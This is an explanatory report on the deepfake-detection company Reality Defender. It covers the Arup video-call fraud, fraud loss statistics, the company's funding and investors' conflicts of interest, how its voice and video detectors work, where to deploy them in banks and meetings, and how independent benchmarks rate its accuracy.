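# Reality Defender: deepfake detection and AI-enabled fraud

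## The company and the fraud it is meant to stop

Reality Defender is a New York company that sells software for detecting AI-generated or AI-altered voices, video and images. Banks, other companies and governments run it on phone calls, video meetings and files they receive. Co-founder Ben Colman is the chief executive, and the company has about 55 employees.

A deepfake is audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not, or so that an invented person seems real. A detector is software that estimates whether AI made or altered a piece of media. It cannot determine whether a payment request is honest, so it cannot identify a scam in which the con artist uses their own unaltered voice.

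Impersonation fraud is much older than deepfakes. The criminal poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a boss, a bank or a relative, and asks for money or access to an account. When the target is a business that pays by wire transfer, the FBI calls this business email compromise, because the request typically comes from a hijacked or imitated email account. The FBI's definition now also covers phone numbers and virtual meetings. Staff could once check a doubtful email by getting the sender on a call, but deepfakes make that check less reliable because they can imitate the sender's voice or face.

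### How Arup lost $25 million

The best-known example began in January 2024, when a finance worker in Hong Kong for Arup, the British engineering and design company, received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer at the firm's head office in Britain. The email invited the worker to a group video conference to discuss confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that the worker was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside. The fullest official account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply that the security secretary, Tang Ping-keung, gave to a legislator in June 2024, which does not name Arup.

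A police superintendent said in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) that everyone else on the call was fake. The fraudsters had taken video and audio of the real people from YouTube and imitated their voices. The false finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and then ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. Police believe the fraudsters recorded the meeting beforehand, so the worker never had a conversation with anyone. The fraudsters then sent more instructions by instant message. Within a week, the worker had transferred HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transactions.

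The worker discovered the fraud after checking with the company. Arup later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images. It told reporters that "none of our internal systems were compromised", according to MyJoyOnline.

Nobody broke into Arup's systems, so network security software had nothing to stop. A deepfake detector running in the video meeting could have raised an alarm only during the call, because the email before it and the messages after it contained no face or voice. A second-channel check, which means confirming a request by another route, such as calling back a number already on file, could have stopped the fraud at any point before the first transfer. A check with the company did expose the fraud, but only after fifteen transfers.

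The Arup fake was also limited because it was a recording and could not answer questions. Newer fakes need not have this limit. Hong Kong police advise asking a caller to turn their head, testing them with questions and verifying any request for money by phone. Only the phone call would still work against a fake that can hold a conversation and move naturally.

The legislator who questioned Tang cited a study that had found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in a year, while police had recorded three cases. One was the Arup fraud. In another, a gang used face-swapping software to take out online loans worth HK$200,000. In the third, a trading company employee sat through a fake video conference of nearly 30 minutes in May 2024 and transferred almost HK$4 million. Both counts could be right, because a study can include attempts that an identity check rejected, while police know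 only about cases that someone reports or that they uncover themselves. The same caution applies to a figure from the identity-security company Entrust that Colman cites in *Reality Defender Secures Strategic Investments from BNY, Samsung Next, and Fusion Fund*. Entrust's figure of one deepfake attempt every five minutes in 2024 amounts to roughly 105,000 attempts that year, but it doesn't show how many succeeded or what they cost.

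### What the official loss figures count

The newest official figures are American, and none of them separates deepfakes from other fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center at $20.9 billion for 2025. The FBI also counted complaints that mention AI for the first time. It found 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses.

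The FBI labels any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence "AI related," so emails and romance scripts written by a chatbot count alongside cloned voices. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million. Some of these scams use fake videos of celebrities and chief executives, but the FBI does not say how many.

The figure closest to the Arup case is the one for business email compromise:

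| Business email compromise, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| Mentioning AI | 135 | $30.3 million |

So AI appears in about 1% of the losses. Arup alone lost more than four-fifths of that $30.3 million in a single week, so one case could change the figure substantially.

The 1% could be too low, because a worker who never learns that the voice was cloned will not mention AI in the complaint. The FBI thinks many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The figure could also be too high, because some of the 135 complaints may concern nothing more than a well-written email. But even if the true share were ten times higher, nine-tenths of the money that businesses lose this way would still go to fraudsters who used no AI, and a perfect detector would not have prevented those losses.

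Consumer figures are larger and even less specific. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, put reported losses to imposter scams at $3.5 billion for 2025, out of about $16 billion for all fraud, and did not break out scams that used AI. Nearly $1 billion went to people posing as businesses, with fake banks taking the largest share. Banks should read that figure with care, because a detector in a bank's call centre cannot analyse a call from a criminal who phones a customer and pretends to be the bank. Such a call never passes through the bank's lines.

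Banks face a different problem when someone applies for an account. In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN (2024), issued an alert about deepfake fraud against financial institutions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that FinCEN had seen a spike in suspicious activity reports describing suspected deepfakes, often involving false identity documents. Because these reports record what banks suspect, they show that banks are worried, and probably that attempts are rising, but they don't measure money lost.

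### From election research to a security company

Reality Defender grew out of a nonprofit research initiative on AI-generated deception, according to its *Company and Culture*. In *Reality Defender vs the deepfake era*, a profile by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, Colman says the project began ahead of the 2020 US election with a tool meant to catch election deepfakes rather than bank fraud. There turned out to be no election deepfakes to catch, and Colman says the team was "quite a few years ahead of the market."

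This history probably explains why sources disagree on the founding year. Reality Defender gives 2021 on its site and in its funding announcement (Reality Defender, 2024). The consulting firm Accenture gave 2018 when it announced its own investment the same day, according to FF News' *Accenture Invests in Reality Defender to Help Fight Deepfake Extortion*. Accenture may have counted from the start of the nonprofit project, and Reality Defender from the start of the business. But Accenture did not explain its date, and Colman dates the project only to before the 2020 election.

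Colman previously led the commercial side of cybersecurity at Goldman Sachs and worked with the partnerships team at Google, according to Steinhardt's *Press Kit*. The company lists two other co-founders, Ali Shahriyari and Gaurav Bharaj, as advisers, not as management. Milos Fulton is chief operating officer and Alex Lisle is chief technology officer. Jacob Seidman directs the applied AI work on images and video, and Surya Koppisetti directs the work on audio. The advisory council leans towards defence and security. Its members include Jennifer Ewbank, who worked on digital innovation at the CIA, and three retired generals.

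### Who paid for it

The startup accelerator Y Combinator took the company into its winter 2022 batch. The company raised its first large round in 2023, and Biometric Update's *Reality Defender expands series A to $33M, integrated by Accenture* names the investors in that round and its 2024 expansion. Three more investors followed in spring 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender secures new investments, wins innovation challenge*. The latest investor is KPMG LLP, the US audit and advisory firm. Umesh (2026) reported its minority stake on 11 September in *KPMG LLP acquires stake in deepfake detection business Reality Defender*.

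| Date | Investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | DCVC (lead) | $15 million, series A |
| October 2024 | Illuminate Financial (lead), Booz Allen Ventures, IBM Ventures, Accenture, Jefferies Family Office; DCVC, Y Combinator and the Partnership Fund for New York City again | Series A expanded to a total of $33 million |
| Spring 2025 | BNY, Samsung Next, Fusion Fund | Undisclosed |
| September 2026 | KPMG LLP | Undisclosed |

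The running total of $33 million includes the first $15 million. Partners from Illuminate Financial and DCVC sit on the board. KPMG's money will help pay for new staff, judging by the headline of Burt (2026), *KPMG investment in Reality Defender backs hiring spree to fight deepfakes*.

### Customers, and organisations that only look like customers

Reality Defender's announcements mention many well-known organisations, but few are confirmed customers. A profile published by AWS lists JPMorgan, Accenture and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton as organisations that Reality Defender serves. Accenture and Booz Allen are also investors. JPMorgan is the only bank named as a customer that has no known stake in the company. The evidence that it is a customer is thin, because AWS supplies Reality Defender's computing and published the profile as promotion, without any statement from the bank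 about what it uses or how well it works. JPMorgan has also given Reality Defender a place in its "Hall of Innovation", which Y Combinator's *Reality Defender* page lists as an award.

BNY, another large bank, is an investor. When announcing the stake, Colman praised the bank's expertise in financial security but did not call it a customer. The other clients are unnamed. Y Combinator publishes the company's claim to have deployed its software for "tier-one banks, media and governments", and Colman told AWS about a "Fortune 10 client" whose phone lines had been attacked.

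The US Defense Innovation Unit and the procurement agency of Japan's defence ministry awarded a joint prize to PeakMetrics and Reality Defender (2025) for a tool against information warfare, which shows government interest but is not a purchase. Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, serves as a sales route by letting agencies buy the software through contracts it already holds. Reality Defender announced that Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, had named it an "emerging innovator" in a report on defence technology. Booz Allen has since invested in the company.

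AWS says that agencies in the US and Britain use the product, but doesn't name them. Public reporting has not identified a federal contract in Reality Defender's own name. This is weak evidence that the company has made no federal sales, because a sale through a reseller will generally appear under the reseller's name and some defence work is not public. A buyer can search USAspending, the federal spending database, or ask the company for a contract number. The Pentagon awarded one known contract for deepfake detection to a competitor, Hive, which it chose from 36 firms, according to Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive*.

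### When the adviser owns part of the vendor

Accenture, Booz Allen and KPMG, which all advise large organisations on security, have invested in Reality Defender and either offer its software to clients or plan to. Accenture said in 2024 that it would build the software into its own deepfake protection service and extend it to its call-centre automation product. KPMG intends to add the software to its cyber and fraud prevention practices.

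This kind of investment is ordinary. In June 2026, KPMG (2026) announced a minority stake in Incentify, which makes tax credit software, and a KPMG service that runs on that software. Owning part of a supplier can give an advisory firm early access to the product and some influence over its development, which may also benefit clients.

Still, these firms have a financial interest in how they advise clients to defend against impersonation. They can charge for installing the detector, and their shares in Reality Defender gain value as its sales grow. They earn much less from recommending a rule that nobody moves money because of a call without first calling back. The sizes of their stakes are mostly undisclosed, so an outsider cannot tell how strongly the shares influence their advice. For a firm as big as KPMG, the shares may hardly matter. The stronger influence may be that a firm has trained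 staff and designed services around one product, which makes it awkward to recommend a rival.

The investing firms' recommendations are poor evidence that the detector works, and three are not much better than one. Investors also buy into companies because they expect the market to grow, and these firms have not published any accuracy tests they ran before investing. This doesn't mean the detector is bad. An investor has presumably examined the company more closely than most customers can, and an adviser that installs a useless product will get complaints from its clients.

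A buyer can reasonably ask the adviser to put in writing what it owns, what it earns on each sale and which competing detectors it tried on the same recordings. If it tried none, its advice is a sales pitch, and the buyer should have someone without a stake run a trial on the organisation's own calls before signing.

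## Placing detection in calls, meetings and identity checks

Before running a trial on its own calls, a buyer needs to know what the detector measures and how much speech or video it requires. These determine where the buyer can use the detector and which frauds it will miss.

### How a recording becomes a score

The process is much the same for every kind of media. The software cuts the recording into short pieces, such as three seconds of speech or a run of video frames. A neural network converts each piece into features, which are numbers describing the sound or picture. A classifier trained on examples of real and fake media turns these into a score. Several models do this in parallel, and the software combines their scores into one result for the whole recording.

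Fake voices come from two main techniques, according to Ren's *What kind of AI-generated audio does Reality Defender look at?*, a company help page. Text-to-speech reads written words aloud in the target's voice. Voice conversion changes one person's speech, such as that of a fraudster on the phone, into another person's voice. Both need only a few seconds of the target's real voice.

Huang's *Audio Detection*, another help page, lists three voice models. One uses general-purpose speech features, and another uses features from a network that the company keeps private. The third compares how a person speaks with what they say, a method that Zhu, Koppisetti and colleagues (2024) describe in detail in *SLIM*. They assume that a real person's tone and emotion vary with their words. Most voice generators handle the voice and the words separately, then join them, which should weaken the link. On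 a small sample, the correlation between style and words averaged 0.31 for real speech and 0.20 to 0.25 for six generators.

That gap was consistent but small, so the researchers trained a network to make it clearer. The first stage of training uses only real speech. One existing network supplies features of speaking style (S) and another supplies features of the words (L). Training compresses both to minimise the average of ‖S − L‖², the squared distance between them at each moment. A second term penalises duplication among the features, because otherwise the network could reach zero distance by giving the same output for every input. In the second stage, a classifier trains on labelled real and fake speech, using both the compressed and the original features.

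The first stage uses no fakes, so it doesn't depend on which voice generators exist. That should help with new generators, although the second stage still relies on examples of old ones.

*AVFF* (Oorloff, Koppisetti and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to sound and lip movement in video. It divides a 3.2-second clip into eight slices, then hides the sound in half of them and the picture in the other half. A network must reconstruct the missing lip movements from the sound and the missing sound from the lips. It learns how the two fit together from real videos, and a classifier then trains on real and fake videos to spot a poor fit. To judge a longer video, the software scores overlapping 3.2-second blocks and averages the results, so a few seconds of fakery in a long genuine video could change the average too little to be detected.

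AVFF needs both sound and picture. Oorloff and colleagues also expect it to have trouble when the sound lags, several people speak or something covers the face, all of which are common in video meetings. *DF-MoE* (2026), a newer detector that is not part of the product documentation, reuses AVFF's features but discards its classification stage to avoid fitting too closely to particular fakes. This suggests that the features AVFF extracts from real video may stay useful longer than its classifier.

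The company's current video product combines three models, according to Huang's *Video Detection*. They examine motion over time, signals in the face across frames, and facial features that tend to differ in fakes. Still images have no motion or sound, so image detectors rely on other evidence. Ben M's *Understanding your Results* lists mismatched lighting, unusual patterns of visual noise and odd edges around a swapped face. Separate models cover pictures from diffusion systems such as Midjourney and from GANs, an older kind of generator.

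The models often disagree because each looks for different traces, and the company advises customers to act on the combined score. Reality Defender's *Media Detail* labels scores of 0 to 44 authentic, 45 to 55 suspicious and 56 to 100 manipulated. The share of recordings with a given score that are fake also depends on how common fakes are among the recordings checked, so it need not be four in five for a score of 80.

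### What the company keeps secret

SLIM is probably close to a working part of the product. One of the voice models has the technical name "rd-slim-aud" and a description that matches the paper, and Bharaj, Koppisetti and colleagues patented the method in *Generalizing audio deepfake detection by exploring style-linguistics mismatch*. AVFF has a looser connection to the product. One current video model checks for lip-sync errors, but none has AVFF's name, so the AVFF paper may not describe the software on sale.

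Reality Defender does not publish its full training data, its trained models or the exact weights that combine their scores. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices, supplies synthetic speech for training the detector, according to its *Advancing AI Safety with Reality Defender*. This should help the detector recognize ElevenLabs voices, but a fraudster can use another generator.

Some secrecy is justified because an attacker who can test a fake against the detector can keep changing it until it passes. However, the company offers a free service for checking audio and images. A buyer should ask whether this service runs the same models as the call product, and how the company identifies people who use it to test their fakes.

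### Matching the product to the channel

The buyer's first decision is which channel to protect. A good place to start is wherever a convincing voice or face can currently move money or unlock an account without any other proof. Reality Defender's *See through deepfakes + take control of AI calls* sets out the current range:

| Channel | Product | What it checks | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
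| Bank call centre | RealCall | Speech during the call | The phone system, agent or fraud team |
| Video meeting | RealMeeting | Samples of each participant's face and voice | The meeting host |
| Remote identity check | RealAPI, or a partner's software | Selfies and videos from the applicant | The identity-check system |
| Uploaded file | RealScan or RealAPI | Files and social media links | The person or application that submitted them |

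Files are the easiest case because an employee can upload a suspicious voice message to RealScan in a browser and wait for the result before acting. RealAPI runs the same check inside the customer's own software. Live channels are harder because the result has to arrive before someone acts on the request.

RealCall receives a copy of the audio from the call-centre platform, so the caller does not have to wait while the software works. Customers also don't have to record a voice sample in advance, unlike with voice biometrics, which compares a caller's voice with one already on file. A good clone may pass the biometric check because it sounds like the customer, while a detector checks for signs of AI regardless of how closely the voices match.

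### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real people. A bank can tolerate more false alarms on a line for wire transfers, where one missed fake can be very expensive, than on a line for balance enquiries. For this reason, Reality Defender's *How real-time voice deepfake detection works in call centers* (2024) recommends setting thresholds separately.

Staff time also limits how low the bank can set the alert threshold. If a line takes 2,000 calls a day and the team can manage 40 extra checks, the threshold must be high enough that no more than 2% of calls cause an alert. The bank can estimate this threshold by running the detector on recordings from the same line before deployment.

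According to Reality Defender's *How a Global Bank Defends Contact Centers Against Deepfake Threats*, an unnamed global bank first ran the detector on recordings. It then sent live results to about 600 staff and created a procedure for handling them. The detector flagged about 960 of 1.7 million calls as synthetic. Reality Defender's *Financial Services* describes these as "not confirmed fraud". The deployment therefore shows that a large bank can run the software, but not how much money it saved.

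The bank also has to decide how to respond to an alert. According to the company, call centres mostly verify the caller without relying on voice, transfer the call to specialists, or send it to fraud investigators. Only the first two can reliably stop a payment during the call, since a review the next morning may be too late.

### One bank call from start to finish

A fraudster who has cloned a customer's voice might call the customer's bank and tell its automated menu, "I need to add a payee." That answer takes about two seconds. Reality Defender's software does not score uploaded audio shorter than 1.5 seconds, and its voice models work on three-second segments. If live calls follow similar rules, the caller's first answer may be too short for a dependable score.

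Regan's *The Agentic AI Caller Problem Nobody's Talking About* gives a detection time of under 500 milliseconds. This is probably the computing time once enough speech has arrived, because half a second of speech is shorter than the minimum length for files. A buyer who wants a result before the phone menu transfers the call should therefore have the menu ask a question that takes a full sentence to answer.

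The fraudster reaches an agent and passes the security questions with stolen personal details. By now the detector has plenty of speech to analyze, and the score is 68. This is above the bank's threshold of 50 for payee changes, so an alert appears on the agent's screen. Without accusing the caller, the agent explains that the bank will call back before adding the payee, then hangs up and dials the number on file. The real customer answers and knows nothing about a new payee, so the bank blocks the change. If the customer had made the original call, the false alarm would have delayed them by a few minutes.

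The callback protects the money here, but it also has weaknesses. The company's case study mentions deepfake calls that got past the bank's callback checks but doesn't explain how. A fraudster could do this by first changing the phone number on file. The agent should therefore call a number that has been on the account for some time, and the bank should apply the same checks to a change of number as to a payment.

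A bank that calls customers back before paying any new payee gets this protection without a detector. The detector is most useful where calling everyone would take too much staff time or annoy too many customers, because it helps the bank decide whom to call. For rare, very large transfers, an automatic callback makes more sense, and a low detector score should never cancel it.

### Video meetings

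RealMeeting joins a Microsoft Teams meeting as a visible extra participant, like an AI notetaker. According to Essig's *User Guide*, it scans people one at a time in the order they joined. It needs 5 to 10 seconds of a visible face and works best with at least three seconds of continuous speech. If the result is "manipulated", the guide advises the host to scan again, avoid confidential topics and end the meeting if necessary. The Zoom version is slower, taking 10 to 15 seconds to capture video and another 15 to 20 to analyze it, according to Essig's *Zoom Deepfake Detection App*. At that rate, checking ten people in turn would take roughly four to six minutes.

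Someone who keeps their camera off and microphone muted can avoid the first scan, because the software moves on after 30 to 60 seconds. The host must then remember to scan that person when they start talking.

Only the meeting's host can run RealMeeting. In the Arup case, the fraudsters sent the invitation, so they probably hosted the meeting, in which case the worker could not have scanned anyone. Companies that rely on RealMeeting should require staff to discuss payments in meetings the company hosts.

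Ordinary video effects can also change the result. Reality Defender's *Spot deepfakes in live meetings before they influence a decision* warns that background blur, skin smoothing and gaze correction alter the video, and advises buyers to test with them. A false alarm can be serious for a job applicant. The user guide suggests that the host blame a "technical issue" when ending a suspicious call, so a rejected applicant might never learn that software had labelled them a fake. An employer should offer another way to prove identity before making a decision.

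### Why identity checks need two kinds of test

A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera when someone opens an account or recovers a password remotely. It is meant to catch presentation attacks, in which a criminal holds up a printed photograph, wears a mask or plays a video on another screen.

A liveness check and a deepfake detector can each miss what the other catches. A deepfake detector may rate a rubber mask, or a genuine video of the customer replayed on a phone, as authentic because neither is AI-generated. A liveness check has a good chance of spotting the mask's surface or the edge of the screen. But a criminal can send AI-generated video straight into the identity-check software in place of the camera feed. The deepfake detector has a better chance of catching that attack, because there is no mask or screen to find and the generated face may blink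 and turn on command.

Salivio (2026), in *1Kosmos & Reality Defender unite to combat deepfakes*, reported that the identity company 1Kosmos had added Reality Defender's software to its existing liveness, document and biometric checks. The combination covers live video sessions as well as recorded images and video. 1Kosmos says large retail and telecoms customers already use it. The company's liveness checks follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing presentation attacks. A good result under that standard does not cover AI-generated video, so a buyer needs separate evidence about that.

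Phone calls have a similar gap. A fraudster can play back a genuine recording of a customer's voice. The recording may satisfy voice biometrics, and it contains no AI-generated speech for a deepfake detector to find. Pindrop, a rival company, looks for traces that the loudspeaker and the room leave in replayed audio.

### When an honest customer sends an AI

Reality Defender spent much of 2026 warning about AI agents that phone call centres, work through the menu and hold a conversation without a human on the line. *The agentic caller always rings at scale* (McConvey, 2026) covered the warning in July. Regan argues that fraud systems based on behaviour miss these agents because the agents use ordinary numbers, answer security questions correctly and move through the menu at normal speed, so the voice may be the only sign that the caller is an AI.

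Many of these callers have done nothing wrong. *Who's Really Calling?* (Brinsmead) distinguishes malicious agents that probe accounts from agents that use a company's phone lines to gather training data. A third group works for real customers who have asked an assistant to check a balance or dispute a charge. Brinsmead says AI agents make up 15% to 20% of calls at peak times in some call centres that serve other businesses. *Agentic AI bots aren't the enemy* (Male, 2026) puts the share at 3% to 5% across the company's deployments and says most of these agents are legitimate. The company profits from concern about AI callers, so buyers should measure the share in their own calls. Its statement that most are legitimate is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest.

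This means an alert for a synthetic voice may not indicate an attack. At the global bank, about one call in 1,800 was synthetic. If AI agents made 3% of its calls, the same 1.7 million calls would include 51,000 synthetic voices, and staff who treated each as an attack would mostly be obstructing customers. Some people who cannot speak also use a synthetic voice on the phone, and a bank that hung up on every such voice would shut them out.

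One Reality Defender customer plays synthetic callers a recording refusing to do business with AI agents, with exceptions for agents it has authorised. Male argues for routing them to an automated service instead, where being mistaken for an AI delays a human caller by only a few seconds. Blocking also lets criminals learn that the bank can detect them. Male's approach is better for routine questions, but it does not establish whether an agent has permission to move money, because phone calls have no common standard for agents to prove whom they represent. A bank should confirm the payment with the customer through a second channel, whether a person or an AI made the request.

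Some agents use only the keypad in the menu. They produce no speech, so the detector cannot assess them until they reach someone and start talking.

### Where deployments go wrong

Male points out that ordinary phone lines discard high frequencies that contain much of the evidence of AI generation. A detector that does well on studio recordings can therefore do worse in a call centre. For uploaded audio, the software may give no score if it finds too much noise, music or more than one speaker. If the software lets unscored calls through, a fraudster could avoid detection by playing traffic sounds or having an accomplice talk in the background. The bank should therefore treat a missing score as a reason to verify a risky request.

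Detectors also need real and fake examples from each language, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Reality Defender's documentation lists English, Spanish and Portuguese among the languages it recognises. A bank with many customers who speak other languages should test the detector separately on calls in those languages.

Staff may also ignore alerts or overreact to them, a risk that Regan's *How Deepfake Detection Works* attributes to a lack of clear rules. At the global bank, 960 flagged calls spread evenly among 600 staff would be fewer than two each. People forget a procedure they use so rarely, so staff would need to practise it with test calls. The bank should also make clear that nobody will be punished for delaying an impatient executive or wealthy client.

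Privacy rules can limit what the organisation records and how long it keeps it. Reality Defender's own accounts of what it stores are hard to reconcile. The Teams guide says RealMeeting stores no recordings, but the product page describes deleting samples as an option administrators can turn on, and the Zoom guide describes an audit trail with recordings. A buyer should get written confirmation of what its version stores and ask its lawyers whether the platform's standard recording notice is enough. If everything is deleted, investigators can't recheck a disputed alert or find out which fakes the detector missed.

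A low score can mislead staff when a fraudster uses their own voice or persuades the real customer to phone the bank. An agent who sees "authentic" on the screen may relax when more questions would help, so a call centre could reasonably show agents only the alerts.

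## Testing how often the detector is right

How much staff should trust an alert depends on the detector's error rates and how common fakes are. Few independent tests include Reality Defender by name, and the most detailed one uses still images instead of calls.

### A hard test on 100 images

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), published in July, tested 36 detectors on the same 100 images. The 79 fakes, hand-picked to be difficult, included selfies with a swapped face, stills from video generators and real photographs in which AI had changed one small area. The other 21 images were genuine photographs. Every detector used a threshold of 0.5.

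Reality Defender came second. It classified 85 of the 100 images correctly. It flagged 66 of the 79 fakes, a detection rate of 84%, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 21 real images, a false alarm rate of about 10%.

Software that answered "fake" every time would score 79% on these images, so an accuracy of 85% is only six percentage points better. One free detector, dima806, scored 81% by flagging all 79 fakes and 19 of the 21 real photographs as fake.

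For this reason, Deshmukh and colleagues ranked the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is high only if a detector does well on both fakes and real images:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of fakes flagged, FN the number of fakes missed, TN the number of real images passed, and FP the number of real images flagged. A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, and guessing scores about 0. Reality Defender scored (66 × 19 − 2 × 13) / √(68 × 79 × 21 × 32), or 0.646. A detector that always answers "fake" scores 0, because its TN and FN are both zero.

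The second measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Reality Defender's AUC was 0.890.

| Detector | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Accuracy | AUC | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
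| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 | 96% | 0.979 | 0.876 |
| Reality Defender | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 85% | 0.890 | 0.646 |
| TruthScan | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 49% | 0.923 | 0.322 |
| Hive | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 45% | 0.900 | 0.290 |
| dima806 (free) | 79 of 79 | 19 of 21 | 81% | 0.655 | 0.277 |
| Always "fake" | 79 of 79 | 21 of 21 | 79% | 0.500 | 0 |

TruthScan has a higher AUC than Reality Defender but missed most of the fakes because the 0.5 threshold was too high for these images. Its scores still separate fake from real well, so a buyer who compares products only at their default settings could reject one that would do better after adjustment.

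The test's main weakness is its small sample. With only 21 real images, the 95% confidence interval for Reality Defender's false alarm rate runs from about 3% to 29%. The interval for its detection rate is narrower, at about 74% to 90%. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each detector once and did not calculate confidence intervals. They also used mostly tiny images, 78 of them no more than 256 pixels on the longer side, so the detectors may do better on a sharp selfie from an identity check.

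The paper discloses no funding and has no statement on competing interests, so a buyer should ask about both before relying on the ranking. The missing information doesn't show a link to any vendor, and the researchers released their code and data so others can repeat the test.

Reality Defender was also the slowest of the five commercial services, averaging 21.9 seconds per image. An employee checking an uploaded file can wait that long, but the delay would make a live identity check difficult.

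Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that only the top two detectors could plausibly be trusted without human review. Their test included only 21 real photographs, which is too few to support this conclusion, and the conclusion is even harder to defend where fakes are rare.

### Why most alerts can be false

Fakes made up 79% of the test images, but they are probably a tiny share of a bank's calls. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is fake. This base rate is an assumption, and the example also borrows error rates from images because no independent test gives them for real bank calls. If d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate, then:

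share of alerts that are fakes = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Of 100,000 calls, 100 are fake. The detector catches about 84 of them, but it also flags about 9,500 of the 99,900 genuine callers. Fewer than 1% of its alerts are therefore fakes. The false alarm rate makes most of the difference:

| False alarm rate | Fakes caught | Genuine callers flagged | Share of alerts that are fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
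| 9.5% | 84 | 9,500 | 0.9% |
| 3% | 84 | 3,000 | 2.7% |
| 1% | 84 | 1,000 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 84 | 100 | 46% |

Even the results in the first row are useful, because the bank would call back 9,600 customers instead of 100,000 and still catch 84 of the 100 fakes. But staff who find that 99 alerts in 100 are harmless will soon stop taking them seriously, and a bank that treated each alert as proof of fraud would almost always be wrong.

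The table's lower rows are also too optimistic, because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually means missing more fakes. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) report results for a detector from their own company, the detection vendor BitMind, on deepfakes that had circulated online. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 58% of fake images and only 24% of fake videos.

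The global bank's deployment suggests that Reality Defender can keep false alarms very low on real calls. The software raised about 960 alerts in 1.7 million calls, so even if every alert was wrong, the false alarm rate would be about 0.06%. This assumes that the software scored all the calls and that the company reported the numbers correctly. The figures don't include how many fakes the software missed, and a threshold high enough to produce so few alerts may have missed many.

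### A much worse result for voices

The newest test that names Reality Defender covers voices, which matter most to a call centre. Podonos, a company that evaluates AI speech, built a set of 4,524 short English clips, half of them real speech and half from about 25 voice generators. Anyone can download the clips, but Podonos keeps the answers private.

In the first results from Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, published in May 2026, Reality Defender caught 96.4% of the fakes it scored but also flagged 53.7% of the real clips as fake. Its accuracy was 71.3%, where guessing would give about 50%. It rejected 17.2% of the clips without scoring them, including all those under 1.5 seconds.

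*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the October ranking, in which Reality Defender came last of 18 commercial entries. Its figures are identical to those in the June table from Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, so they almost certainly come from the original run in May and would not reflect any improvement since then.

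The ranking also has conflicts of interest. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, which came first. Podonos's website promotes its work with Resemble AI, which led in May and June. Podonos ran Reality Defender's software itself, while most later entrants ran their own and sent in the answers. Under rules introduced in October, vendors can see their result before deciding whether to publish it. All this could make the rivals look better, but it doesn't explain why Reality Defender flagged more than half of the real voices as fake.

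One possible explanation is that the threshold was too low for these recordings. Selvarajan and colleagues note that a Reality Defender system reached an equal error rate of 5.5% in ASVspoof 5, a public research challenge in 2024, meaning that at one threshold it missed 5.5% of fakes and flagged 5.5% of real clips. The low number of alerts at the global bank also suggests that the call product uses a different threshold or model. Or the detector may handle the test's real speech badly, since much of it is people reading aloud, as in audiobooks. The published error rates don't show which explanation is right, so a buyer should ask the company to explain the result and show which model and threshold its call product uses.

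Podonos also found that processing took 1.52 times as long as the clip, including the time to send it over the internet. A live service has to process audio faster than it arrives, or it falls further behind as the caller talks. Podonos tested uploaded clips, so this result may not apply to RealCall.

Podonos has since released versions of the same clips that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls, but it had not published any results for them by the end of October. A bank would learn more from those results than from the results for the studio versions. A buyer can ask Reality Defender to take part.

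There is even less evidence on live video. No independent test of RealMeeting appears to be public. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a research prototype that tracks where someone looks during a two-person call. It was 82.5% accurate on recordings the researchers made themselves, using two face-swapping methods. They warn that it could mistake people with a squint for deepfakes because their gaze differs from its training examples.

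### What to measure in a trial

These results differ too much for a buyer to rely on the error rate from any one of them. Podonos advises buyers to test detectors on a sample of their own traffic. The test should measure the false alarm rate and the detection rate at the same threshold, because a vendor can make either rate look excellent at the expense of the other.

Showing with 95% confidence that the detector's false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 genuine calls without a false alarm. This is because, if the detector flags none of n genuine calls, the 95% upper limit for the rate is roughly 3/n. The buyer should investigate any call that the detector flags, since the recordings may contain a deepfake that nobody noticed.

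To measure the detection rate, the buyer has to make fakes. It can clone the voices of staff who agree to take part and play the cloned speech through its real phone lines. With 200 fake calls and a detection rate near 84%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The fakes should come from several generators, including one released after the detector's last update, because the detection rate for one generator is a poor guide to the rate for others.

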